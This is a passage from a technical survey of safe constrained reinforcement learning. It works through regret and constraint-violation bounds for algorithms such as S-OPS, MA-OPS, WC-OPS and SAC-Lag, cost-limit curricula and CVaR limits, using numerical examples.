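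2. It chooses a candidate policy optimistically. The candidate only has to be feasible if costs and transitions are as favourable as the data allow. Among such policies, the agent moves gradually towards those that seem to earn more reward.
3. It estimates the candidate's cost pessimistically, assuming that costs and transitions are as unfavourable as the data allow. Call this estimate w.
4. If w is within the limit, the agent runs the candidate. Otherwise it tosses a weighted coin to choose between the baseline and the candidate, and follows the chosen policy for the whole episode.
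5. It records what it observes and returns to the first step.

Optimism keeps the best feasible policy among the candidates even when the agent has little data about it, while pessimism protects the agent if the optimistic guess is wrong.

The weight of the coin follows from the constraint. Let c₀ be the baseline's expected cost, b the limit and λ the probability of running the baseline. The expected cost of the episode is at most λc₀ + (1 − λ)w, so the agent needs

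λc₀ + (1 − λ)w ≤ b, which gives λ ≥ (w − b)/(w − c₀).

S-OPS uses the smallest λ that satisfies this condition. If there are several constraints, it calculates λ for each and uses the largest.

In a simple example, a robot's episodes have 10 steps, each with a cost of at most 1. The limit on expected cost per episode is 2, and the baseline policy has an expected cost of 1. Before the first episode the robot has no data, so it must assume that the candidate policy costs 10. It must therefore run the baseline with probability (10 − 2)/(10 − 1) = 8/9. If the candidate does cost 10, the expected cost is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 10 = 2, which is at the limit.

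If the baseline's cost is 1.9 instead, the robot must run it with probability 8/8.1 = 80/81, so it can explore in only one episode out of 81. Cutting the baseline's margin from 1 to 0.1 makes exploration nine times rarer.

The robot can run the candidate more often as its pessimistic estimate falls:

| Pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost | Chance of running the candidate if the baseline costs 1 | Chance if the baseline costs 1.9 |
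|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 25% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 2.2 | 83% | 33% |
| 2 or less | 100% | 100% |

If w and the candidate stay the same, the agent runs the baseline (w − b)/d times on average before it runs the candidate once. In the example, that is 8 times with a margin of 1 and 80 times with a margin of 0.1. Each baseline episode may earn much less reward than the best feasible policy would, so the regret bound contains the factor 1/d.

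Stradi and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in all episodes with probability at least 1 − 5δ, or 95 per cent when δ = 0.01.

### From Liu and colleagues to the current bound

The first algorithms with sublinear regret in unknown CMDPs, including those of Efroni and colleagues, allowed total violations of order √K. In 2020, Zheng and Ratliff avoided violations, but their agent had to know the transition probabilities, and its regret bound grew with the 3/4 power of training time. Liu, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) that an agent can combine zero violation with regret of order √K without knowing the transition probabilities, provided that it knows a strictly feasible policy and rewards follow fixed probabilities.

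The OptPess-LP algorithm starts more cautiously than S-OPS. It runs only the baseline until a pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost falls below the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the limit. In the example with a limit of 2 and a baseline cost of 1, the midpoint is 1.5. By then, policies that differ only slightly from the baseline also have pessimistic cost estimates within the limit, so the agent can begin to explore them. From then on, in each episode it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimates are within the limit.

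The agent loses reward in both stages. For d below 1, the opening stage can last about 1/d² episodes. In the second stage, the pessimistic test may exclude the best policy for a long time. OptPess-LP compensates by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried, and this bonus must be larger when d is small. The resulting regret bound is √K/d + 1/d².

Liu and colleagues also proposed OptPess-PrimalDual for an agent that does not know a strictly feasible policy but knows that some policy achieves a particular expected cost below the limit. The algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier and a limit stricter than the real one, which it relaxes as training continues. Total violation stays below a constant, but only when safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones. CV-OPS later achieved a constant bound on positive violation without requiring knowledge of an achievable cost.

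Two later papers tightened the regret bound for agents with a known baseline. *DOPE* (2021) kept zero violation and reduced the bound by a factor of the square root of the number of states, which is ten for an environment with 100 states. Its algorithm uses optimistic estimates of transitions and rewards, and pessimistic estimates of costs. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) introduced DOPE+, which improved the bound's dependence on episode length.

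The bound for DOPE+ gives a rough idea of how much reward an agent loses by training safely. Apart from a factor that depends on the number of states, its leading term exceeds a known lower bound for learning without constraints by a factor of the episode length divided by the margin d. With 10 steps per episode, this factor is 10 for a margin of 1 and 100 for a margin of 0.1. These factors compare proven bounds, so the actual loss of reward may be smaller.

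S-OPS extended zero violation to rewards that change arbitrarily, but its original regret bound was of order √K/d² for d below 1. Zuo and Stradi reduced this to √K/d with a better proof and the same exploration method. The original proof counted the full error in the candidate's estimated cost in every episode, even though the candidate rarely runs when d is small. The new proof weights each error by the probability that the candidate runs. For d = 0.1, this lowers the factor multiplying √K from 100 to 10.

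### The least that strict safety can cost

A better algorithm cannot remove the dependence on the margin altogether. Stradi and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's positive violation grows more slowly than √K, its regret is at least of order √K/ρ in some environments. Their proof compares two environments that an agent can hardly tell apart.

In a version with simple numbers, the cost limit is 0.5 and there are 10,000 rounds. A cautious action has a reward of 0 and an average cost of 0.4, so ρ is 0.1. A bold action has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of either 0 or 1 each time, with an average of exactly 0.5 in a mild world and 0.50125 in a harsh one. Suppose an algorithm keeps to the limit in every round with high probability.

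1. In the harsh world, the cautious action must offset the bold action's small excess. The algorithm has to take it with a probability of at least 0.00125/0.10125, or 1.23 per cent. Over 10,000 rounds, that makes about 123 cautious rounds.
2. The algorithm can't reliably tell which world it is in. After 10,000 trials of the bold action, the standard error of its average cost is 0.005, four times the difference between the worlds. With a probability of nearly three quarters or more, the algorithm is therefore at least as cautious in the mild world.
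3. In the mild world, the best feasible policy always takes the bold action, so every cautious round loses 0.5. The total regret is about 62.

If the cautious action had an average cost of 0.49, ρ would be only 0.01. Each cautious round would offset much less of the excess, so the algorithm would need about 1,111 cautious rounds and its regret would be about 556.

The same example shows why the theorem stops applying when violations of order √K are allowed. Taking the bold action every time in the harsh world produces a total violation of 12.5, or √K/8. An agent allowed to exceed the limit by that much could always take the bold action and have no regret in either world.

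The factor 1/ρ has an even larger effect on training time. If regret is √K/ρ, the average loss per episode is 1/(ρ√K). Ignoring constants, reducing this average to 0.01 takes 10,000 episodes for ρ = 1 and a million for ρ = 0.1. These figures concern the reward lost during training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) addresses the separate question of how many episodes are needed to return a good final policy.

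### Finding a better baseline without breaking the limit

Stradi and colleagues' lower bound depends on ρ, but the regret bound for S-OPS depends on d, which can be much smaller. For example, a robot may know only a policy that barely meets the limit even though a much safer one exists. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi showed that the robot can find a safer baseline without violating the constraint during the search.

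Before pursuing reward, their algorithm, MA-OPS, looks for the policy with the largest margin under the most favourable costs and transitions the data allow. It then calculates that policy's margin under the least favourable ones. If this pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic one, the policy becomes the new baseline. If not, the agent runs the policy at a rate that satisfies the mixing rule, collects more data and tries again. MA-OPS keeps the original baseline if its margin is already at least half the optimistic estimate.

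With high probability, the optimistic estimate is never below ρ, so the chosen baseline has a margin of at least ρ/2. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with this baseline for the rest of training. The total regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), and Zuo and Stradi prove a lower bound of the same order, up to logarithmic factors.

The term √K/ρ is the reward the agent continues to lose through caution during training. The agent has to offset the possible excess constraint cost of actions whose safety it cannot yet confirm, and it loses less reward doing this if it has a baseline with a large margin. The term 1/(dρ) is the reward it loses while finding that baseline, starting from a poor one, and this loss doesn't grow with the length of training.

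For a million episodes with ρ = 0.5 and d = 0.01, √K/d is 100,000, ignoring constants. The new bound is 2,200, of which 2,000 is for the continuing loss and 200 is for the search. The search term is the larger of the two when K is below 1/d², which is 10,000 episodes for d = 0.01 and a million for d = 0.001.

Some performance is unavoidably lost to searching because a small margin allows very few experiments. Zuo and Stradi prove this using environments where the cost limit is again 0.5 and the agent knows a baseline action with a cost of 0.5 − d. Two other actions earn more reward, but the agent doesn't know which has an average cost of 0.5 − ρ and which has 0.5 + 2ρ. To stay safe in both cases, it can give the two unknown actions a combined probability of at most 2d/(ρ + 2d).

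With ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.001, that is one experiment in 51 episodes. Telling the two actions apart takes on the order of 1/ρ² experiments, or 100 if we ignore constants. The agent therefore spends about 5,000 episodes, nearly all of them on the baseline, before it can safely exploit the better action. In general, ignoring constants, it needs 1/ρ² experiments and can safely run one in every ρ/d episodes, which gives the term 1/(dρ).

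The baseline margin depends on what the agent knows as well as on how safe the policy is. Zuo and Stradi require only an upper bound on the baseline's expected cost. If a policy costs 1 but the designer can only guarantee that it costs no more than 1.9, the agent must explore as rarely as if the cost were 1.9. Measuring the cost of an existing safe policy more precisely can therefore speed up learning, even if the policy does not change.

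The upper and lower bounds match only in how they depend on K, d and ρ. The environments in the lower bound have one state and three actions, while the upper bound also grows with the size of the environment. For 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, the upper bound multiplies 1/(dρ) by 400 million. If each step earns between 0 and 1, regret over a million episodes can't exceed 10 million, so for margins of 1 or less the bound is too loose to be useful for such a run. The result establishes how regret changes with the margins, but it can't be used to predict how much reward a particular robot will lose.

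### When no policy has room to spare

Some tasks have feasible policies but no strictly feasible one. For example, a delivery robot might have an energy limit that is just enough for its most energy-efficient route. The task's Slater margin ρ is then zero, and every bound that contains 1/ρ becomes infinite.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with an algorithm called WC-OPS, first released in 2025. If costs follow fixed probabilities, its regret and cumulative positive violation are both of order √K, with no dependence on ρ. In exchange, it does not guarantee constant or zero violation. A robot whose safest policy lies exactly on the limit has no slack to offset any excess cost from an experiment.

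SV-OPS also needs only a feasible policy to exist, and for fixed probabilities, OptCMDP, a 2020 algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, had already achieved the same rates for both regret and positive violation. WC-OPS adds the ability to handle both fixed probabilities and costs that change arbitrarily between episodes, without requiring advance knowledge of which case applies. It normally estimates each cost by a simple average. If the total violation exceeds a threshold that it would be unlikely to reach under fixed probabilities, WC-OPS gives more weight to recent costs.

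The guarantees are much weaker when costs change arbitrarily. The violation still grows no faster than √K, but only in the measure that allows cancellation. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear violation and sublinear regret against the best policy that satisfies the constraints on average over the run. WC-OPS therefore aims for only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward attainable without constraints. Here ρ is a stricter margin, between 0 and 1, which a policy must maintain at every step it may take and in every episode. The fraction is zero at ρ = 0, 20 per cent at ρ = 0.25 and 50 per cent at ρ = 1, the largest possible margin. Without a strictly feasible policy, the bound on violation still holds, but the agent has no useful guarantee of reward.

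In small simulated environments with fixed probabilities, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues found that WC-OPS had about the same regret as OptCMDP but clearly lower constraint violation. WC-OPS also had lower regret and violation than a method based on Lagrange multipliers.

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) extends learning without a strictly feasible policy to environments with a linear structure, which lets an agent generalise between states. Its algorithms achieve regret and violation of order √K even when rewards and costs change arbitrarily, and one of them does so for positive violation. However, the agent must see the full reward and cost functions after each episode, including for actions it did not take, which is impossible for a robot that discovers hazards only by driving into them.

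### What a limit on expected cost still permits

The zero-violation guarantee applies to the expected cost before the agent tosses its coin. If the coin selects the untested candidate, the agent follows it for the entire episode. In the example with a limit of 2, the cost of the first episode averages 1 if the robot runs the baseline and may be 10 if it runs the candidate. The cumulative positive violation is zero in either case.

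The first candidate is also poor, because both S-OPS and MA-OPS start with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. In the search phase of MA-OPS, the robot keeps tossing the same coin until this policy has run once. With a baseline cost of 1, the chance that the policy runs within the first ten episodes is 69 per cent.

Longer episodes allow greater harm. Suppose a Safety Gym robot has episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 on expected cost per episode, and a baseline policy with an expected cost of 5. The mixing rule lets the robot try a policy it knows nothing about in about one episode in 50. That policy could spend every step in hazards, for a cost of 1,000, or 40 times the limit, and the robot would still satisfy the constraint.

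Assigning a higher cost to serious accidents makes them less likely but does not rule them out. If a crash costs 1,000, the limit is 2 and the baseline costs 1, the robot may still run an unknown policy in one episode out of 999. Only an infinite crash cost would rule out such a policy, and the robot could then never explore a policy that might crash.

OptPess-LP avoids this danger at first, because it runs only the baseline until it has gathered enough data. But the policies it tries afterwards also only have to keep expected cost within a limit, so a rarely chosen action can still cause great harm in a single episode.

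## Does allowing violations in training give a better final policy?

A designer who can tolerate some harm in training may accept violations if they lead to a better final policy. The regret bounds above measure the reward lost while the agent learns, but this designer cares only about how good the final policy is and how many episodes it takes to find. Allowing violations clearly helps an agent that knows no safe policy, but the theory suggests a much smaller benefit for an agent that already knows a policy well below the limit.

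### What an agent learns from a violation

The best feasible policy often lies exactly on the limit, so the agent has to find out which policies reach it. For example, the robot has a limit of 10 on its expected cost-return and can take a detour with a cost of 0. If the short route has a cost of 20, the robot should take it half the time. If the cost is 11, it should take the short route 91 per cent of the time, and if the cost is 200, only 5 per cent. A robot that always takes the detour can't tell these cases apart. A few drives along the short route would reveal its cost, but each would have a cost above 10.

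An agent learns less from later visits to a state than from the first few. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) analyse an agent that must avoid unsafe states at every step. A state is unsafe if its average cost exceeds a threshold, and the agent sees only noisy costs. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, treats a state as safe until even the lowest plausible estimate of its cost is over the threshold. If a state's average cost exceeds the threshold by g, SUCBVI needs about 1/g² visits to recognise it as unsafe, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each visit adds g to the total violation, so these visits add about 1/g altogether.

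With an excess of 0.5, the agent needs 4 visits to recognise that a state is unsafe, for a total violation of 2. With an excess of 0.05, it needs 400 visits, for a total of 20. The agent therefore needs many visits to borderline states, each doing little harm, but can recognise a very dangerous state almost at once. A robot that sits in a deep hazard for 500 steps collects hundreds of observations it doesn't need. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposed EMCC, the measure of consecutive unsafe steps described earlier, to gauge severity. A high value is also a sign that much of the harm taught the agent nothing.

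Violations also help identify safe states from which the agent may be unable to avoid an unsafe one. For example, a car may be in a safe position but moving too fast to stop before a wall. SUCBVI records which states have followed each action, then works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks a state as potentially unsafe if every available action might lead to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. Each newly observed transition improves these markings, and the number of possible transitions is finite. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least g, the total violation therefore has a bound that does not grow with the length of training, apart from logarithmic factors.

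An agent can also learn without violations if it starts with a set of policies known to be safe. In *ActSafe* (2024), the agent explores by trying the policies in such a set whose outcomes its model predicts least well. The case for allowing violations is strongest when no such set is available.

### A nearly safe final policy and a safe one

In February 2026, Liu, Li and Yang calculated how many episodes an agent needs if it may violate the constraint while learning. Their paper, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, distinguishes two requirements for the final policy, both of which must hold with high probability:

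- relaxed feasibility: the expected return is within ε of the best feasible policy's, and the expected cost-return is at most b + ε;
- strict feasibility: the expected return is within ε of the best feasible policy's, and the expected cost-return is at most b.

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ρ the Slater margin, which the paper writes as ζ. Apart from constants and logarithms, relaxed feasibility takes SAH³/ε² episodes and strict feasibility takes SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²), which is H²/ρ² times as many. With 10 steps per episode, this factor is 100 if ρ = 1 and 10,000 if ρ = 0.1.

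With 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, the formulas give:

| Requirement for the final policy | Slater margin | Episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | Any | 40 million |
| Strict feasibility | 1 | 4 billion |
| Strict feasibility | 0.1 | 400 billion |

The first formula matches the known lower bound for unconstrained learning. Therefore, if the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, the constraint does not increase the order of the training time.

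Strict feasibility requires more episodes because the agent has to aim below the limit to allow for errors in its estimates. Suppose it aims for b − Δ. It could do this by mixing the best policy with the safest one, running the safest with probability Δ/ρ. An episode earns at most H, so mixing lowers the expected return by at most HΔ/ρ. To keep this loss within ε/2, the agent sets Δ = ρε/(2H), which is 0.005 for ρ = 1 and 0.0005 for ρ = 0.1. Its estimates must then be accurate to about Δ instead of ε. The number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the required accuracy, so it rises by a factor of order H²/ρ².

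No algorithm can avoid this increase. In 2022, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári proved a lower bound of the same order for an agent that can sample any action in any state. The bound also applies to an agent that has to reach each state by acting, because the first agent could simulate everything the second does.

The algorithm requires finitely many states and actions, and it needs ρ as an input. Liu, Li and Yang also assume the agent knows the reward and cost functions, so it only has to learn the transition probabilities, though they state that the results extend easily to unknown functions. The algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier to solve an estimated version of the problem, and updates its transition estimates only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

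While the algorithm learns, its violation grows like √(SAH³K) over K episodes, plus terms that depend on its settings. Safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones in this measure. In the relaxed example, an average excess of 0.1 over 40 million episodes would add up to 4 million. For strict feasibility, the violation bound subtracts Δ for every episode, so it eventually falls to zero, but with ρ = 1 it first rises to about 20 million, ignoring constants. The proven bound thus allows more violation during training when the final policy must be safer.

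The final policy is a random mixture of all the policies used in training, so strict feasibility holds only on average over them.

Violations may not shorten training for an agent that knows a safe baseline. With the zero-violation algorithms of the previous section, such an agent has an average regret of about 1/(ρ√K) once K is large enough. Bringing this below ε takes about 1/(ε²ρ²) episodes, the same dependence on ε and ρ as in the bound for strict feasibility here. All the policies in that run are feasible, so their mixture is too. The two bounds do differ in how they grow with the number of states and steps.

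Xiong and colleagues found that near-safety under their step-wise constraint requires similarly few extra episodes. Their second algorithm, SRF-UCRL, explores without seeing any rewards and must then produce a near-optimal policy for whatever reward function the designer chooses. The policy's expected total excess must be at most ε. This safety requirement adds a term proportional to S²AH²/ε to the number of episodes, which already includes a term proportional to H⁴SA/ε². With the same 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε of 0.1, the requirement adds 10 per cent to the number of episodes.

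### The case for bold exploration at the start

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, argue that an agent with no known safe actions should explore boldly at first. It has to try actions that look risky to find a safe policy, and trying them early leaves more episodes in which to use what it learns. In their setting, an action is safe if its average cost is at most zero, and every state has at least one safe action.

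The LSVI-AE algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of each action's future reward and uses the lowest plausible estimate of its cost. If this lowest cost is above zero, the algorithm multiplies it by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward estimate. It then takes the action with the highest score. Unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, the weight never falls. It rises with every violation and is at least about k in episode k.

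For example, suppose a bold action has an estimated future reward of 5 and a cautious one 3. The agent takes the bold action while its lowest plausible cost is below zero, because there is no penalty. If this cost rises to 0.1 after some trials, a weight of 10 gives a penalty of 1, and the agent still chooses the bold action because its score of 4 is higher than 3. With a weight of 100, the penalty is 10 and the agent switches to the cautious action.

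Wei and colleagues prove their bounds for environments in which m numerical features describe each state and action, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The violation bounds count every unsafe step and allow no cancellation. For costs that are also linear, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Measure | Upper bound for LSVI-AE | Lower bound for any algorithm |
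|---|---|---|
| Regret | √(m³H⁴K) | Hm√(HK) |
| Total violation | H√(mK) | √(HK) |

The upper and lower bounds depend on the number of episodes K in the same way, but in both rows they differ by a factor of √(mH), which is 20 for m = 40 features and H = 10 steps.

The lower bound on violation applies to the worst environment for a given number of episodes. It is compatible with the constant bound for SUCBVI because unsafe actions in the worst case may exceed the limit by arbitrarily little. Xiong and colleagues prove a related lower bound that links violation to performance. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 in every environment (about 0.42 per episode when H = 10), then its expected violation must be at least of order √(SHK) in some environment.

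Allowing violations in training makes up for not knowing a safe action in advance, but it doesn't lead to a better policy than cautious exploration with that knowledge. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang had already proved the same regret bound as LSVI-AE's in 2021 for an agent that knows a safe action in every state and, with high probability, stays safe throughout training. Their method needs more assumptions about the environment, including linear costs, whereas LSVI-AE also handles a broader class of cost functions.

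Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on Frozen Lake, a simulated 10 × 10 grid in which the agent must reach a goal without hitting hazards. The agent moves in the intended direction 90 per cent of the time and slips sideways otherwise. Over 1,000 episodes of 15 steps, LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as an unconstrained algorithm, with a much lower constraint cost. A version with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier learned little, but it lets safe steps offset unsafe ones, so it enforced a different constraint. The experiment included no cautious algorithm with a known safe action, so it can't show that allowing violations in training gives a better final policy than avoiding them.

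### Confining the violations to an opening phase

If violations are unavoidable, the designer may prefer to have them all at the start, when people can clear the area and watch the robot. CV-OPS does this for a single reward. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) extends the approach to agents with several goals, such as a delivery robot that should be fast and save its battery. The designer states a preference between the goals, and the agent looks for a safe policy that fits this preference.

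Most of their paper assumes that the agent knows a strictly feasible policy, but one version of the algorithm, CSTRL-US, assumes only that such a policy exists. It begins with an estimation phase, in which it ignores rewards and searches for a safe baseline much as CV-OPS does. With high probability, every policy after this phase is safe, including the final one.

For limits on total cost, the estimation phase lasts about (H⁴S²A + nH²)/ρ² episodes, where n is the number of constraints. Li and colleagues achieve the 1/ρ² dependence that Stradi and colleagues had expected from a better learning procedure. The total violation is at most H times the number of episodes in this phase, however long training continues.

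The phase can still be extremely long. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, one constraint and ρ = 1, the formula gives 400 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the agent knows a safe policy with a margin of 1 but not its cost, it only has to run that policy for about 100 episodes to measure the cost, again ignoring constants and logarithms, and it commits no violations.

A related version explores once, before a preference is specified, and can then compute a safe policy for any preference without returning to the environment. One opening phase with violations can therefore be enough to produce many final policies. If a delivery firm later decides that battery life matters more than speed, its robot does not need another dangerous phase.

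### A looser limit in training than in deployment

The methods so far accept violations because the agent lacks knowledge. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) instead proposes relaxing the limit during training to help the agent explore. Its example is rescue workers who can survive for only three minutes in freezing water but train in warmer water, where they can stay for 15.

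The agent faces two CMDPs that differ only in their cost limits. The training limit is at least as high as the deployment limit, and may be infinite in a simulator. After a fixed number of training episodes, the agent must produce a policy that earns as much reward as possible within the deployment limit.

A small grid world called RiverGrid shows why a looser limit can help. The agent must cross at least five river tiles to reach its goal and may enter no more than five, so the best policy is to go straight across. Shperberg and colleagues tried PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which changes the policy in small steps and estimates the cost of each change. Both algorithms learned to stay at the starting point under the strict limit, but found the way across when the limit started high and gradually fell.

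In a second layout, the agent may enter only one river tile, but it can walk around the water. Starting with a relaxed limit made the final policy worse here. With every fixed schedule for lowering the limit, both algorithms ended with a policy that violated the strict limit, while training under the strict limit from the start found the safe route around the water. An agent that has first learned to cross the river may not abandon that route when the limit is lowered.

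The method, called a cost-limit curriculum (CLiC), has three fixed schedules. If the limit is to fall from 100 to 25, for example, it stands at about 53 halfway through training under the exponential schedule, 62.5 under the linear one and 78 under the cosine one. A fourth, dynamic schedule responds to the agent:

1. It compares the average return and cost over two successive blocks of episodes. If either has changed by more than 10 per cent, the limit stays where it is.
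2. If both are stable and the cost is within the current limit, the schedule lowers the limit slightly below the agent's recent cost.
3. If both are stable but the cost is too high, it adds random noise to the policy so that the agent tries something else.

The dynamic schedule found the safe path in the second RiverGrid layout.

Shperberg and colleagues then trained a simulated car in the most crowded Safety Gym environments, where it had to reach a goal, push a box or press buttons. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with relaxed limits for the first 95 per cent and the strict limit for the rest. They repeated every combination five times. The table shows the gain in return over the same algorithm trained under the strict limit throughout, as a range across the three tasks.

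| Schedule | Gain over PPO-Lagrangian | Gain over CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Dynamic | 40–900% | 15–80% |

Every schedule improved both algorithms on every task, although the largest percentages may partly reflect a low baseline, since a return that rises from 1 to 10 has gained 900 per cent. The exponential schedule, which tightens the limit fastest at first, added the least cost during training and brought the smallest gains. But more violation did not always bring more return. The cosine schedule added the most cost but was the best fixed schedule in only one task. The dynamic schedule beat the cosine schedule on every task while adding about as much cost as the linear schedule.

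Later work supports tightening limits gradually but also shows that looser limits don't guarantee better performance. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) adjusts the limit based on the agent's current performance. It proves that, in a simple tree-shaped environment, this makes training faster than imposing the strict limit from the start. One application is teaching language models to reason in fewer words, where a violation during training only means an answer is too long.

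*OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for simulated robot hands, compared four limits on motor power, from 4.32 to 144. CPO played less accurately under the two stricter limits, but CUP, another constrained algorithm, had its lowest final accuracy under the loosest limit. With only three runs per limit, small differences may be due to chance. Each limit stayed the same throughout training, so the experiment tests how strict a limit should be, not whether to relax it temporarily.

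### Paying for the violations and checking the result

A better final policy is worth the violations in training only if the agent and everyone near it can survive them and somebody can pay for the damage. Suppose a robot trains for 10,000 episodes while its limit falls linearly from 100 to 25 unsafe steps per episode. If it always uses its full allowance, it takes 375,000 more unsafe steps than a fixed limit of 25 would permit. At a repair cost of £0.10 per step, the extra damage costs £37,500. If the better policy earns £0.50 more per episode, it has to run for 75,000 episodes to recover this. A firm that copies the policy to a thousand robots may recover it in weeks. This calculation doesn't apply if an unsafe step can kill somebody, because no amount of later return makes up for a death.

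The designer can also choose how many extra unsafe steps to allow and calculate the training limit from that. To allow at most 100,000 in the same run, the limit should start at 45. Shperberg and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for CPO, but it includes an error term for every update because CPO can overshoot its limit. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, the term is 1,400 times the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose the action. If that change is only 0.1, the possible overshoot is 140, which is more than the limit itself.

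Relaxed training also does not guarantee that the final policy meets the strict limit. In the Safety Gym experiments, the policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian met it, but those trained with CPO did not, with or without a curriculum. The formulation assumes that only the limit changes between training and deployment. A robot that trains in foam padding may move differently once the padding comes off, so the costs measured in training may no longer apply.

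The final policy therefore needs to be tested under deployment conditions. The last 500,000 steps of each Safety Gym run contain 500 episodes. If cost-returns have a standard deviation of 50, their average over 500 episodes has a standard error of about 2.2. A measured average of 20 would then be good evidence that a fixed policy meets a limit of 25, but an average of 24 would not.

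## What changes when the worst episodes are limited, and not the average?

A limit on the average cost-return allows some episodes with very high cost, so a designer may instead limit the average cost-return of the worst episodes. The agent then reacts sooner and more strongly to bad episodes, but it still has to experience some of them first. SAC-Lag, a widely used algorithm that limits the average, helps explain why, because the best-known algorithm for limiting the worst episodes is a modification of it.

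### How SAC-Lag limits the average cost

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for doing its task. In 2020, Ha and colleagues added a cost limit, enforced by a Lagrange multiplier. Yang calls the result SAC-Lag. The agent learns five things at once:

- a policy, π(a | s);
- a reward critic Qʳ(s, a), which estimates the future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy;
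- a cost critic Qᶜ(s, a), which does the same for cost;
- a weight on cost, ω, which is the Lagrange multiplier;
- a weight on randomness, β.

The agent stores every step it takes and trains on random samples from this memory. Training moves each critic's estimate towards the reward or cost observed at a step plus the critic's own estimate for the next step. The policy then changes to reduce the average of

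β log π(a | s) − Qʳ(s, a) + ω Qᶜ(s, a).

The last two terms favour actions with high reward and low cost. The first term is lowest when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, so it encourages exploration.

After each update of the policy, the weight on cost changes by roughly

step size × (average of Qᶜ(s, a) − b),

where b is the cost limit. The weight never becomes negative.

The critics discount future costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one, so the limit must be discounted too. Yang assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode, which turns a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps into a discounted limit of 2.5. Real costs often come in bursts, and Yang concedes that the assumption is not strictly correct. The examples below ignore discounting.

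### Why the violations come before the correction

The weight on cost responds to the cost critic, which learns only from steps the agent has already taken. In the earlier example, the robot has a limit of 10 and two routes. The short route has a cost of 20 and a return of 10, and the detour has a cost of 0 and a return of 6. The short route scores higher until the weight reaches 0.2, when its penalty of 20 × 0.2 = 4 cancels its extra return.

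Suppose the weight starts at 0, the step size is 0.001 and the robot drives once per update. If the critic had the correct cost from the start, the weight would rise by 0.01 per update, and the robot would switch after 20 drives through the hazards, when the weight reached 0.2. But an untrained critic may start with an estimate of 0. If each update closes 5 per cent of the gap to the true cost, the estimate doesn't pass the limit until the 14th update, and the weight stays at 0 until then. The weight reaches 0.2 at about the 50th update, by which time the robot has exceeded its limit by a total of 500. A step size ten times larger still allows about 23 violations, because the weight can't rise until the critic's estimate passes the limit.

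Yang accepts early violations as unavoidable for an agent that knows nothing about its environment. An agent that stops exploring too soon might also settle on the first tolerable route it finds. SAC-Lag therefore sets a minimum for the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are. The weight β rises when entropy is below this minimum and falls when it is above.

A random turn beside a hazard can cause a violation. For safety-critical tasks, Yang recommends requiring little or no minimum randomness, so that the final policy can become nearly deterministic. SAC-Lag also limits exposure to harm by reusing stored experience, which usually lets it train with fewer steps in the environment than algorithms that must collect new data for every update.

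### A robot that passes on average and fails in the tail

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost-return of the worst share α of episodes, equals the ordinary mean when α = 1. If cost-returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

CVaR = μ + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point below which a share α of that distribution lies. The factor that multiplies σ is 0 for α = 1, about 0.8 for α = 0.5 and about 1.75 for α = 0.1.

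Take a robot with a mean cost-return of 20, a standard deviation of 10 and a limit of 25:

| Risk level α | Episodes that count | CVaR | Within the limit of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 20 | Yes |
| 0.9 | Worst nine-tenths | 22 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Worst half | 28 | No |
| 0.1 | Worst tenth | 37.5 | No |

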